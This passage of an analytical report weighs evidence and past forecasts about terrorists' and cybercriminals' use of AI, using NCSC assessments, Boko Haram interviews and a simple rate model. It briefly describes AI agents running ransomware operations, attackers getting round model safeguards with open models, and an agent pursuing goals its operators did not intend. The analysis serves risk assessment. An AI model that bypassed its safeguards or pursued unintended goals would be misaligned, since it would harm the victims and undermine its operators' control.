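Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' attacks, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviewees were recalling events, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience. But members of rival factions described similar arrangements, which makes it unlikely that one person invented them.

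### The case that AI only makes terrorists more efficient

Sceptics among terrorism researchers accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more. As of May 2026, they argued that generative AI makes existing activities more efficient but does not create new kinds of attack. They condensed Clarke and Newman's checklist and Cronin's checklist into three tests: capability, availability and effect.

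Capability here means what the tool can actually do for a terrorist. The sceptics saw clear gains in producing propaganda and researching targets. But terrorists could already research targets from a laptop, and chatbots sometimes invent facts. The sceptics found little evidence that anyone had used a chatbot to devise a new method of attack, and unconventional weapons would still require much skill.

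AI's main advantage for terrorists is its availability, because chatbots are cheap and easy to use. But only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique were online in 2025, and both countries face serious terrorist threats. Using a chatbot can also leave evidence for the police.

The sceptics thought AI helped least with propaganda's effect on its audience. People filter propaganda through their existing beliefs and friendships, so ten times as many posters will not produce ten times as many recruits. Everyone else, including governments, can also produce more material, which competes for the same attention. Propagandists who rely on AI also risk their standing with their own followers, which Baele and Brace called "legitimacy hazard".

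CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) likewise expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists' use of AI can still grow rapidly under this view. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, highlighted the growing number of cases, while Broekaert and Clarke warned against assuming that the tactics a new technology makes possible will transform terrorism.

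### Why groups might hold back

Wells considered several factors that could explain why violent extremists had been slow to adopt generative AI:

- AI had brought them only limited benefits;
- some had ideological objections;
- a group's structure, priorities and outside contacts could discourage new technology;
- counterterrorism work got in the way;
- they lacked skills or resources;
- safeguards and content moderation worked;
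- hierarchical or ageing groups failed to see the opportunity.

Wells doubted the last three explanations because organised criminals faced similar obstacles and had still adopted AI faster than terrorists. Many tools are free and easy to use, and long-established criminal hierarchies had adopted them. Moderators who fail to remove ordinary extremist material are also unlikely to be catching most AI-made extremist material. Wells suggested that many terrorist groups, especially where terrorism is worst, may find their present methods good enough.

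His comparison probably made criminals look more advanced than they were. He cited the market in chatbots without safeguards as one sign of their progress, but Hughes and colleagues found few forum members who had any success with these products.

### The case for greater concern

Most of the factors on Wells's list concern groups. A lone attacker doesn't have to persuade a leader or worry about disappointing followers, and a chatbot can partly replace the colleagues he lacks. In the United States, lone attackers matter more than organisations. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, counted 92 suspects and perpetrators in 2025 and could link only 12 of them to specific groups.

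Severe attacks are also too rare for a change in their rate to be detected quickly. Suppose a country suffers an attack with more than ten deaths once every two years on average, and AI doubles that rate. If the attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing no more than one in two years falls only from 74% to 41%, so seeing one or none in that time would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the rate.

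Publicly known cases mostly involve people who were caught or died, so anyone AI helped to avoid detection is likely to be missing. These cases can also overrepresent AI use, because stored chat logs make it easier to prove than a conversation with a friend. The public record can miss a great deal about organised groups too. According to the Boko Haram study, the factions' training programme had been running for about two years when Wells described terrorists' use of AI as "largely ad hoc and experimental" in September 2025.

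### Which premises still hold

The Boko Haram study undermines the sceptics' view that terrorists' use of AI was limited and mostly low-stakes. The sceptics were already wrong about Nigeria when they said this. The study also weakens the argument that poor internet access limits terrorists' use of AI, since a few connected laptops can serve a whole faction if commanders pass on the answers.

Newer models have made two of the sceptics' other premises outdated. GAO's checked plans suggest that invented facts are less of an obstacle than they were, although a novice may still be unable to spot the remaining errors. The sceptics also pointed out that AI had not greatly disrupted cybercrime, but they relied on forum research by Hughes and colleagues that at that point ended in December 2025, before attackers took up agentic frameworks around September 2026. None of the terrorist cases described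 here involved such a framework, but the sceptics can no longer cite cybercrime as an example of slow adoption.

Their points about persuasion and practice have held up better. Audiences have no more attention to spare when a newer model comes out, and Boko Haram's motorcyclists still had to learn to jump.

### Frequency, severity and novelty

Documented use of AI is increasing from a very low level. For 2025, Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 plots and attacks in the United States and Europol counted 45 in the European Union, a total of 119. At that rate, there would have been about 218 in the 22 months that ICCT covered, and the eleven AI-assisted plots ICCT counted would be about 5% of them. This is only a rough minimum, because the sources define incidents differently and cover slightly different countries.

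The true share is probably much higher. If 40% of attackers used chatbots casually, as other people do, about 87 of the 218 cases would involve one, even if AI had not caused any extra attacks. Wells expects AI to appear in more prosecutions as chatbots replace search engines, and warns that this may reflect everyday habits more than innovation.

No recorded attack has been shown to be deadlier because of AI. Tumbler Ridge was the deadliest of the lone attacks described here, and the lawsuit's most serious allegation about practical help concerns avoiding detection. Such help could matter more than advice on weapons, because it might allow an attack that the police would otherwise have stopped. Former Boko Haram members described stronger bombs and better-coordinated attacks, but nobody has measured the resulting casualties. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan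 terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, described a major AI-assisted attack as still to come, a question of "when — not if" unless Congress acted.

The weapons have not been new. Lone attackers used guns, knives and homemade bombs, and firearms featured in 69% of Zoschak and Keneally's incidents. Juelich calls Boko Haram's use of AI "conventional". The new elements are a chatbot that takes part in an attacker's fantasies and an armed group with staff assigned to consult AI. Some of the group's former members also told Juelich that it had considered mass-casualty weapons, which she treats as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

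## How past forecasts of technological misuse turned out

Warnings that terrorists will turn to mass-casualty weapons go back decades, so some can be compared with what happened. Scoring a forecast properly requires a clearly defined event, a deadline and a probability, and few official warnings have included all three.

### Predictions of mass-casualty terrorism

In September 1999 a US government commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, published its view of the world up to 2025. As Hoffman recounts, it warned of "an attack on U.S. cities by independent or state-supported terrorists" with weapons of mass destruction. It gave no probability for such an attack. It also expected terrorists to become less hierarchical and better networked.

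Two years later, hijackers armed with box cutters killed nearly 3,000 people. The commission had been right that terrorists wanted to kill Americans on a huge scale, but wrong about the weapon. According to Hoffman, no more than 14 terrorist attacks in the twentieth century had killed over 100 people, and none had killed over 500. A forecaster who relied on that record would have thought the September 11 attacks extremely unlikely. But the record was a better guide to weapons. Hoffman cites a database of about 200 cases of bioterrorism and biological crime, which killed ten people in total.

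In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The attacks support the commission's forecast weakly at best. Anthrax is a biological weapon, but the FBI blamed a scientist at an Army laboratory, and five deaths are far fewer than the commission had in mind.

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of 85 experts on national security and the spread of weapons. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%, a radiological attack at 40%, and a major biological attack at about 33%. Lugar put the combined risk of an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, including chemical ones, as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

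Nobody had carried out a nuclear, radiological or major biological attack by mid-2015. But in August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, so the combined forecast came true if a chemical attack by a government counts. For nuclear weapons, at least, most of the experts had terrorists in mind, and about four in five thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack.

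In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively and urgently. The commission, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

No such attack took place by the deadline, in the ordinary sense of "weapon of mass destruction". American criminal law defines the term to include most bombs. In April 2013 federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one, for an attack that killed three people with two pressure cookers filled with explosives. Hardly anyone would call the forecast a success, although by the legal definition it came true eight months early.

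The Hart-Rudman commission thus predicted a kind of attack that did happen but named the wrong weapon, while the Graham-Talent commission and most of the Lugar forecasts described attacks that did not happen. Terrorists were interested in such weapons. Hoffman describes an al-Qaeda agent's attempt to buy uranium in the early 1990s, and arrests in Turkey and Iraq in 2013 over suspected work on sarin. But the forecasts were about use, and interest is only the first step toward obtaining a weapon. The Graham-Talent commission also reasoned partly from the worldwide spread of biotechnology, which affects attackers' abilities more than their actions.

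### The NCSC's forecasts of January 2024 and May 2025

Britain's NCSC states its forecasts about AI more carefully, using a standard British intelligence scale on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The table lists some of its main judgements.

| Published | Forecast | Likelihood | Horizon | Position in December 2026 |
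|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain | January 2026 | Plausible, but no reliable measure |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 | Did not happen, on public evidence |
| May 2025 | AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly through existing methods | Highly likely | 2027 | Fits events so far |
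| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 2027 | Depends on the definition |
| November 2026 | Ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware | Highly likely | 2028 | Too early to judge |
| November 2026 | China and Russia routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 2028 | Too early to judge |

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each with different parts of an attack. The agency expected novices to gain most in phishing and nothing in lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network). In making malware and other tools, it expected AI to give novices a moderate uplift, from a low base, and organised criminals only a minimal one. In the forum research by Hughes and colleagues,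 however, AI mostly helped members who could already program. The comparison is loose, because a competent forum member is not an organised gang, but it suggests that the agency expected AI to help novices more, and sooner, than it did.

The agency also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would show that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons. In its 2025 review, the NCSC classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, according to the British Parliament's research office, POST. The NCSC had counted 89 such incidents the year before. For the year to August 2026 it counted 80, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). By that test, these figures would mean that AI greatly helped attackers in 2025 and then stopped helping them.

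The counts may not be comparable. In April 2026, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate had been fairly steady since the previous October. Four a week would produce more than 100 incidents in those six months, which is hard to reconcile with 80 for the whole year unless the NCSC changed its definition. The agency had been satisfied with its forecast much earlier. Its annual review for 2024 already described criminals as "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks" (NCSC, 2024). That is useful testimony because the agency has access to secret intelligence, but the agency was also judging its own forecast.

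The agency's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, said that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would have to remain involved. Fourteen months later, a language model carried out the entire JadePuffer ransomware operation, so that judgement now looks shakier. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), the AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds during the attack. A specialist at Sysdig, the security firm that uncovered the case, thought that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

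JadePuffer was automated from end to end, but it was not very advanced. An analyst at another security firm told Axios that the bitcoin address for the ransom might have been a hallucination, and that the agent had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. Both flaws would make such attacks less profitable. But AISI's December tests showed models breaking into a well-protected network unaided. The event forecast as unlikely has therefore happened if "development" includes a laboratory demonstration, though no public case clearly qualifies if it means an advanced attack on a real victim.

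Even a clear case would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a probability of 25–35% should happen about three times in ten. Testing such estimates requires many forecasts, and the agency has published only a few on AI.

Other parts of the 2025 assessment have done well. The NCSC thought it highly likely that the most important development would be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws. Martin reported that by the autumn of 2026 AI was helping to uncover flaws so quickly that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers also seem to be exploiting flaws more. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites an annual Verizon study in which 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. That share could have risen partly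 because criminals used stolen passwords less often, and it does not show how many attackers used AI.

The agency also came close to predicting how AI would reach ordinary attackers. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial AI tools for testing security, then sell access to others. Artex, the framework behind many of the autumn's attacks, was a security-testing tool, but its developer released it for free.

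### Right direction, wrong date

In December 2025, an observer could reasonably have concluded that forecasts of an AI crime wave had failed. Three years after ChatGPT's release, most members of cybercrime forums were using AI for spam and routine programming, and the espionage campaign Anthropic had just exposed was a single striking exception.

Events in the autumn of 2026 overturned much of that verdict. Within nine months, attackers were regularly using AI in intrusions. Forecasters who had predicted this were right, but they expected it too soon. Predictions of a large rise in total cybercrime are still unproven.

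Some people say such developments prove them right, though they never named a date. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's main cybersecurity agency, who called the news of the espionage campaign "chilling stuff that we've been expecting for years". He may well have expected it, but an expectation with no deadline can never be proved wrong, so its coming true is little evidence of the forecaster's good judgement.

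Predicting misuse too early can also have practical consequences. A company that hired extra security staff in 2023 to deal with AI-run intrusions would have paid them for three years before the attacks became common. But a company that waited for evidence of widespread use would have had only weeks to react.

### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's most recent assessment, published in November 2026, extends to 2028. Constantin reports that the annual review released at the same time made two main predictions, that hostile states would routinely use AI and that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, adds that the agency expected attackers to use AI more to extend existing methods than to find new flaws. According to the review's chapter on AI, the NCSC's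 *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

The ransomware forecast has a likelihood and a date, but "AI-powered malware" could mean several things. If it includes any malicious program that a criminal wrote with a coding assistant, the event may already have happened without anyone noticing. If it means malware that consults a language model while it runs, investigators would be more likely to recognise it. The prediction is also less bold if attacks are common. *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that about three-quarters had links to states, which leaves roughly 50 for everyone else,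 including ransomware gangs. With that many incidents, a single case involving AI would not be surprising.

In a separate forecast from June 2026, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought it "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale by 2028. Mercer reports that a parliamentary answer on 8 July called this "highly likely", which raises the probability from 55–75% to 80–90% on the official scale. The agency may have changed its mind, or somebody may have used the words loosely, so anyone scoring the forecast will have to decide which version to use.

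The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, a phrase that is not on the scale. The NCSC's announcement three weeks later of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only partly supports the warning, because a rise in one kind of attack doesn't establish that the total number of incidents is unprecedented. A forecast of, say, more than 300 nationally significant incidents by August 2027, counted the same way as in 2025, would have been much easier to check.

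New capabilities can make even a recent assessment out of date. On 1 December, less than a month after publishing its forecasts for 2028, the NCSC called AI's latest progress in hacking a "major step change". It had acknowledged in 2025 that technical surprises were likely.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

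The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI companies protected their models better against misuse.

Most participants did not expect models to reach that level on the test until after 2030. Further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, before the study came out. Forecasters can therefore expect a capability to arrive later than it does, even though earlier predictions about terrorism expected attackers to use available weapons sooner than they did. The models' success on the test does not show that the rest of the experts' reasoning is correct, because novices in the laboratory trial did not become competent by using models with similarly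 high scores.

The main estimates will take a very long time to check. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%, and at 1.5% it is still 86%. If no epidemic occurred, it would take about 250 years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one. Shorter-term questions are more useful, such as when a model will pass a test or how much it will help people in a trial. In its later work on laboratory skills, the institute asked forecasters about such a trial. The answers to these questions can reveal mistakes within a year or two, although they cover only some of the steps that lead to an attack.

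### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

A warning may look like a false alarm because it led people to prevent what it predicted. Al-Qaeda's biological programme shows why this is hard to rule out. Hoffman reports that experts thought the group was at least two to three years from making enough anthrax for a weapon when it carried out the September 11 attacks. American forces then invaded Afghanistan and overran one of its weapons camps. Without the invasion, the group might have had a usable weapon by about 2004, although many programmes with optimistic timetables fail.

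The invasion was a response to September 11, however, not to the Hart-Rudman report. Defenders of a warning need to show that somebody acted on it, and that the action stopped people who would otherwise probably have succeeded. The Graham-Talent commission made this especially difficult, because its forecast applied only if governments failed to act urgently enough. No attack occurred, so the commission could say that governments had done enough, but it could also have explained an attack by saying they had done too little.

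Officials may also issue warnings for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. According to Hoffman, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted the government to respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A government that follows this rule acts the same way whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so it has little incentive to find out which is right.

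The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this problem better. Its experts gave one estimate with safeguards and another without, so a later reader can compare events with the estimate whose conditions applied. The NCSC also made a conditional forecast in 2025, when it said that critical systems might become more vulnerable if defences did not improve.

### A very small sample

Only three of these predictions have a numerical probability, a deadline that has passed and a reasonably clear outcome. All three come from Lugar's survey, and they concern nuclear, radiological and biological attacks. The Graham-Talent forecast could be a fourth if "more likely than not" counts as a numerical probability and one ignores both the condition attached to the forecast and the legal meaning of its key term. The NCSC's judgement about AI before 2025 would also qualify if the agency had defined "advanced".

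Three failed predictions from the same 85 people are not much evidence. Even if their estimates were exactly right and the three kinds of attack were independent, there was a 29% chance that none would occur in ten years (0.71 × 0.60 × 0.67). A sceptic who gave each attack only a 5% chance would have put that figure at 86%. The outcome was about three times as likely under the sceptic's estimates, which is a reason to lean towards lower estimates but far from proof that the experts exaggerated.

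The sample is also biased, because people remember dramatic warnings and rarely record the attacks that nobody foresaw. The NCSC's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 could soon add several cases, but only if the agency says before those deadlines which incidents count as advanced, automated or AI-powered.

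## Whether the lag should lower or raise forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

There are too few past forecasts to tell how much to allow for slow adoption. But a simple model can show where to make that allowance, and why the same lag can be a reason to lower one forecast and raise another.

### A rate model with invented numbers

For any one type of attack, the number of successes in a year equals

actors × attempts per actor × (share using AI × success rate with AI + remaining share × success rate without AI).

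Suppose that 1,000 actors each make two attempts a year, and succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results at four levels of adoption.

| Share using AI | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Total | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 190 | 220 | 20 |
| 60% | 360 | 80 | 440 | 240 |
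| 100% | 600 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

An attack is AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in it. A success is additional if it would not have happened without AI. At 60% adoption, AI users succeed 360 times, but 120 of those successes would have happened anyway, so only 240 are additional. Counts of AI-enabled attacks include all 360. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, include any use of AI in support of a cyberattack.

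AI may also attract people who would never have attacked without it. If 500 of them join, all use AI and make two attempts each, they add 300 successes, bringing the total at 60% adoption to 740. In this example, the newcomers add more successes than existing attackers gain by improving. Real newcomers are hard to count because some apparent newcomers would have attacked anyway with a cruder tool.

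The model assumes each attacker makes two attempts a year, but AI can change that number too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. If the 600 AI users in the example made six attempts each instead of two, the total at 60% adoption would be 1,160 instead of 440.

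The lag is a reason to lower a forecast based on capability and, if attackers will eventually adopt the method, to raise one that extends the recent trend. Suppose 200 attacks succeed each year without AI, and a test shows that AI triples the success rate. A forecaster who assumes that every attacker will use it predicts 600 successes. If only 5% of attackers have adopted it by then, the true number is 220. Another forecaster sees successes rise from 200 to 220 and predicts 240 for the following year. If adoption jumps to 60% that year, the true number will be 440.

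A two-year lag should greatly lower a forecast for next year but have much less effect on one for 2035. But some methods never become common among attackers, and forecasts of their use should be lowered whatever the date.

### How researchers estimate the terms

Multiplying the terms is easier than finding out what they are. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the research into three stages, which give the framework its name:

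- Plausibility: can the system do the harmful task at all, even once?
- Performance: how well, reliably and cheaply does it do the task, compared with the tools attackers already have?
- Observed use: do real attackers use it, and if so, which ones, for what and how often?

In the rate model, performance tests help estimate the success rate with AI, and observed use helps estimate the share of attackers using it. A plausibility test shows only that success is possible. In 2023, for example, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it did not test whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

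Evidence that AI can do a harmful task well also doesn't show that anyone is using it for that task. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. Legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. People could evidently use AI to fake public opinion, but the experiment could not show whether anyone was doing so.

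Observed use can correct mistaken guesses about who will misuse a technology and how. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. However, observed use covers only the attackers someone has noticed, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that attackers who ignored one generation of a tool may adopt the next. Their framework also deals mainly with people who use AI, and much less with agents that act on their own.

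Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticise researchers who treat capability tests as measures of risk. A full risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A capability test does the first of these and only part of the second. To estimate how often attackers will use a capability, they would also ask whether it

- cuts the cost of an operation;
- lets attackers run many more operations at once;
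- makes an attack possible for people with little skill;
- helps the attack get past defences.

They assess the consequences by asking who would use the capability, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people carry out attacks.

Phishing shows that their list cannot reliably predict adoption. AI-written emails seemed to do well on all four points, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw little sign that criminals had taken them up. Writing may never have been the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also suggested that researchers had tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley has argued that scammers deliberately send implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, more convincing emails could be a disadvantage. Adoption may also have risen without showing in the phishing totals, since Mengesha and colleagues report that the proportion of malicious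 emails written by AI had doubled by mid-to-late 2024.

The framework did better on intrusion. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated chatbot assistance as a moderate risk, but warned that it would rise considerably if somebody released an open-source tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Artex, the free software behind many of the attacks in autumn 2026, was close to the tool they described.

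One objection is that nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. One reply is that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection still has some merit, because a test can show that a capability has arrived even when it can't show how many attacks will follow.

### What the quantitative models leave out

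Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They tried to put a number on the attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, then multiplied the four to estimate yearly damage.

The researchers began with a baseline from before attackers used AI widely, and divided each attack into the steps an intruder must complete. Experts then estimated how each number in the baseline would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain test problems. A simulation combined these estimates and their uncertainty. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play the part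 of several experts.

With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. No single term explained the increase across all the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. In the one scenario that both human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates of the increase were much larger, in some cases more than ten times the model's. The results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the experts were right.

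Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker makes full use of AI, which amounts to setting the share using AI in the rate model to 100%. They also assume that safeguards don't stop attackers and that defenders don't respond. Because of these assumptions, they warn readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

A forecaster could adjust for adoption, but the adjustment depends on which attackers use AI as well as how many do. Suppose that full use of AI would triple the damage, but only 20% of attackers use it. If those attackers are typical, damage rises by 40% (0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4). If they are the busiest attackers and make half of all attempts, damage doubles (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

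*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm with AI, subtracts the harm that would have happened without it, and adjusts for how freely people can use a model. Its baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which puts the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of individual Americans and figures for global spending on security.

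Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a company with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to keep attackers' access below about 1.5% of what public access would give them to avoid adding more than $1 billion a year in harm. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. The figure deserves little confidence because they chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration. But even an increase that large would be hard to detect, because the baseline is uncertain by $900 billion. Repeating the same surveys every year would probably detect a change better than comparing separate estimates of the total.

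Anterola and colleagues also applied their method to biological weapons, but found too little evidence to produce a number. Published models of cyber risk are scarce too. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 study of worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, notes that few such models explain how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which record how each probability depends on others, so that new evidence about one part of an attack changes the estimates for the rest. These networks would suit forecasts of adoption, because skill, access to tools and success tend to go together. But they still need data, and data on how many attackers use AI are the hardest to get.

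### Reasons to lower the forecast

Low base rates are the best reason to doubt predictions of extreme attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as one that leaves about 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far, so predicting one requires strong evidence.

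A forecast based on the historical record assumes that the next few years will resemble it, but most of the record comes from years when AI could do little for an attacker. Low base rates also don't apply to common crimes. If criminals already make millions of attempts a year, even a small improvement in their success rate produces many more victims.

Another reason to lower forecasts is that help with one step of an attack does little if the other steps remain hard. The 2025 laboratory trial directly supports this, but applying its result to other attacks or newer models is an inference. Packaged tools weaken the argument because they can ease several steps at once, as Artex did for intruders, but they can't do the same for laboratory work that a person must do by hand.

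Old methods may also be good enough. An attacker has little reason to switch until a new method is reliable enough to be the better choice. This is a strong argument against expecting new kinds of attack, and terrorists' past choices of weapons support it. The argument is much weaker for AI-enabled attacks in general, because attackers can use AI to improve old methods. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* cites an OpenAI report that malicious users often use AI to speed up their existing methods.

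Defenders' own use of AI could cancel much of the attackers' gain. If it halved both success rates in the invented example, to 5% without AI and 15% with it, full adoption by attackers would produce 300 successes instead of 600. That is still 50% more than the original 200, so defenders would have to cut the success rate with AI to 10% to prevent an increase.

We can only infer how far defenders will go. Murray and colleagues cite the view that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The attacks in autumn 2026 give this view some support, because most of them exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed with ordinary good practice. Defenders have an adoption lag too, and forecasts that allow only for the attackers' lag will be too low.

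Safeguards on AI models held back the forum members that Hughes and colleagues studied, but did little to stop attackers who ran Artex with open models. Safeguards are therefore a good reason to lower forecasts only for attacks that require the best commercial models. Even for these attacks, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, companies cannot refuse every request that might help an attacker, because many look innocent.

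### Reasons to raise it

AI will increase attacks most where it eases whatever most limits the attackers. An AI agent can supply labour to criminals who are short of it. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in a month is an example, but one case doesn't show how common such criminals are. The same agent would help much less if a group's main problem is laundering money or finding people willing to risk prison. Forecasts therefore need separate evidence for each type of attack that AI eases the main constraint.

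A long lag can make the eventual increase in successful attacks larger and more sudden, because AI tools can improve while attackers wait to adopt them. In the rate model, suppose that attacks using AI succeed 15% of the time when the tools first appear. If 60% of attackers adopted the tools at once, successes would rise from 200 to 260. If the same attackers waited until the success rate had reached 30%, successes would rise from 200 to 440.

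Capability has grown quickly. Anterola and colleagues list the results of AISI tests in which models tried to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model released up to February 2026 completed the attack. Two models released that April did, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Still, the change from no successes to several shows that attackers who waited would have had much better tools.

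The prediction of a sudden jump is an inference, and it may be wrong because defenders can use the same delay to prepare. If they fix the weaknesses that the new tools exploit, some of the capability disappears before anyone uses it. The case for a jump is strongest where defenders are slow and the capability lasts, as with industrial equipment that owners rarely update.

Once somebody has packaged a capability, it can spread quickly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) argued that attackers' limited use of AI was "an unstable equilibrium" because cheap automation tends to spread even when it is imperfect. Early phishing kits and exploit frameworks were unreliable, but criminals still made money with them.

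The paper's examples are all successful tools, so they overstate how often this happens. But the prediction came true for intrusion within about seven months. Hughes and colleagues describe a possible next step, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would combine existing criminal services and be sold on forums as a source of passive income. Nobody has yet shown that such a product exists.

Fast growth after a slow start also happens outside software. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The 2020 figure alone would have given a forecaster little reason to predict more than 100 attacks the next year. However, drones are a physical technology, and Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill has spread between conflicts so far, but knowledge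 of AI has not.

The most speculative argument is that an AI agent could choose the method itself. Someone who told an agent only to obtain money would not have to know about a new technique, learn it or give up a familiar one. This would bypass the habits that have slowed adoption in the past.

Agents can take harmful steps that nobody asked for. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an early example of an autonomous model pursuing goals its operators did not intend. The incident does not show that criminals' agents will choose new methods. An agent might prefer established techniques for the same reason people do, because they work. The known Artex attacks relied on ordinary hacking tools, and people still chose the targets. Terrorists care about the message a method sends, so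 letting an agent choose the method could defeat the purpose of the attack.

### What a quiet period proves

People who doubt that AI will lead to serious attacks often point out that none has happened yet. The more often one would have expected such an attack, the stronger this evidence is.

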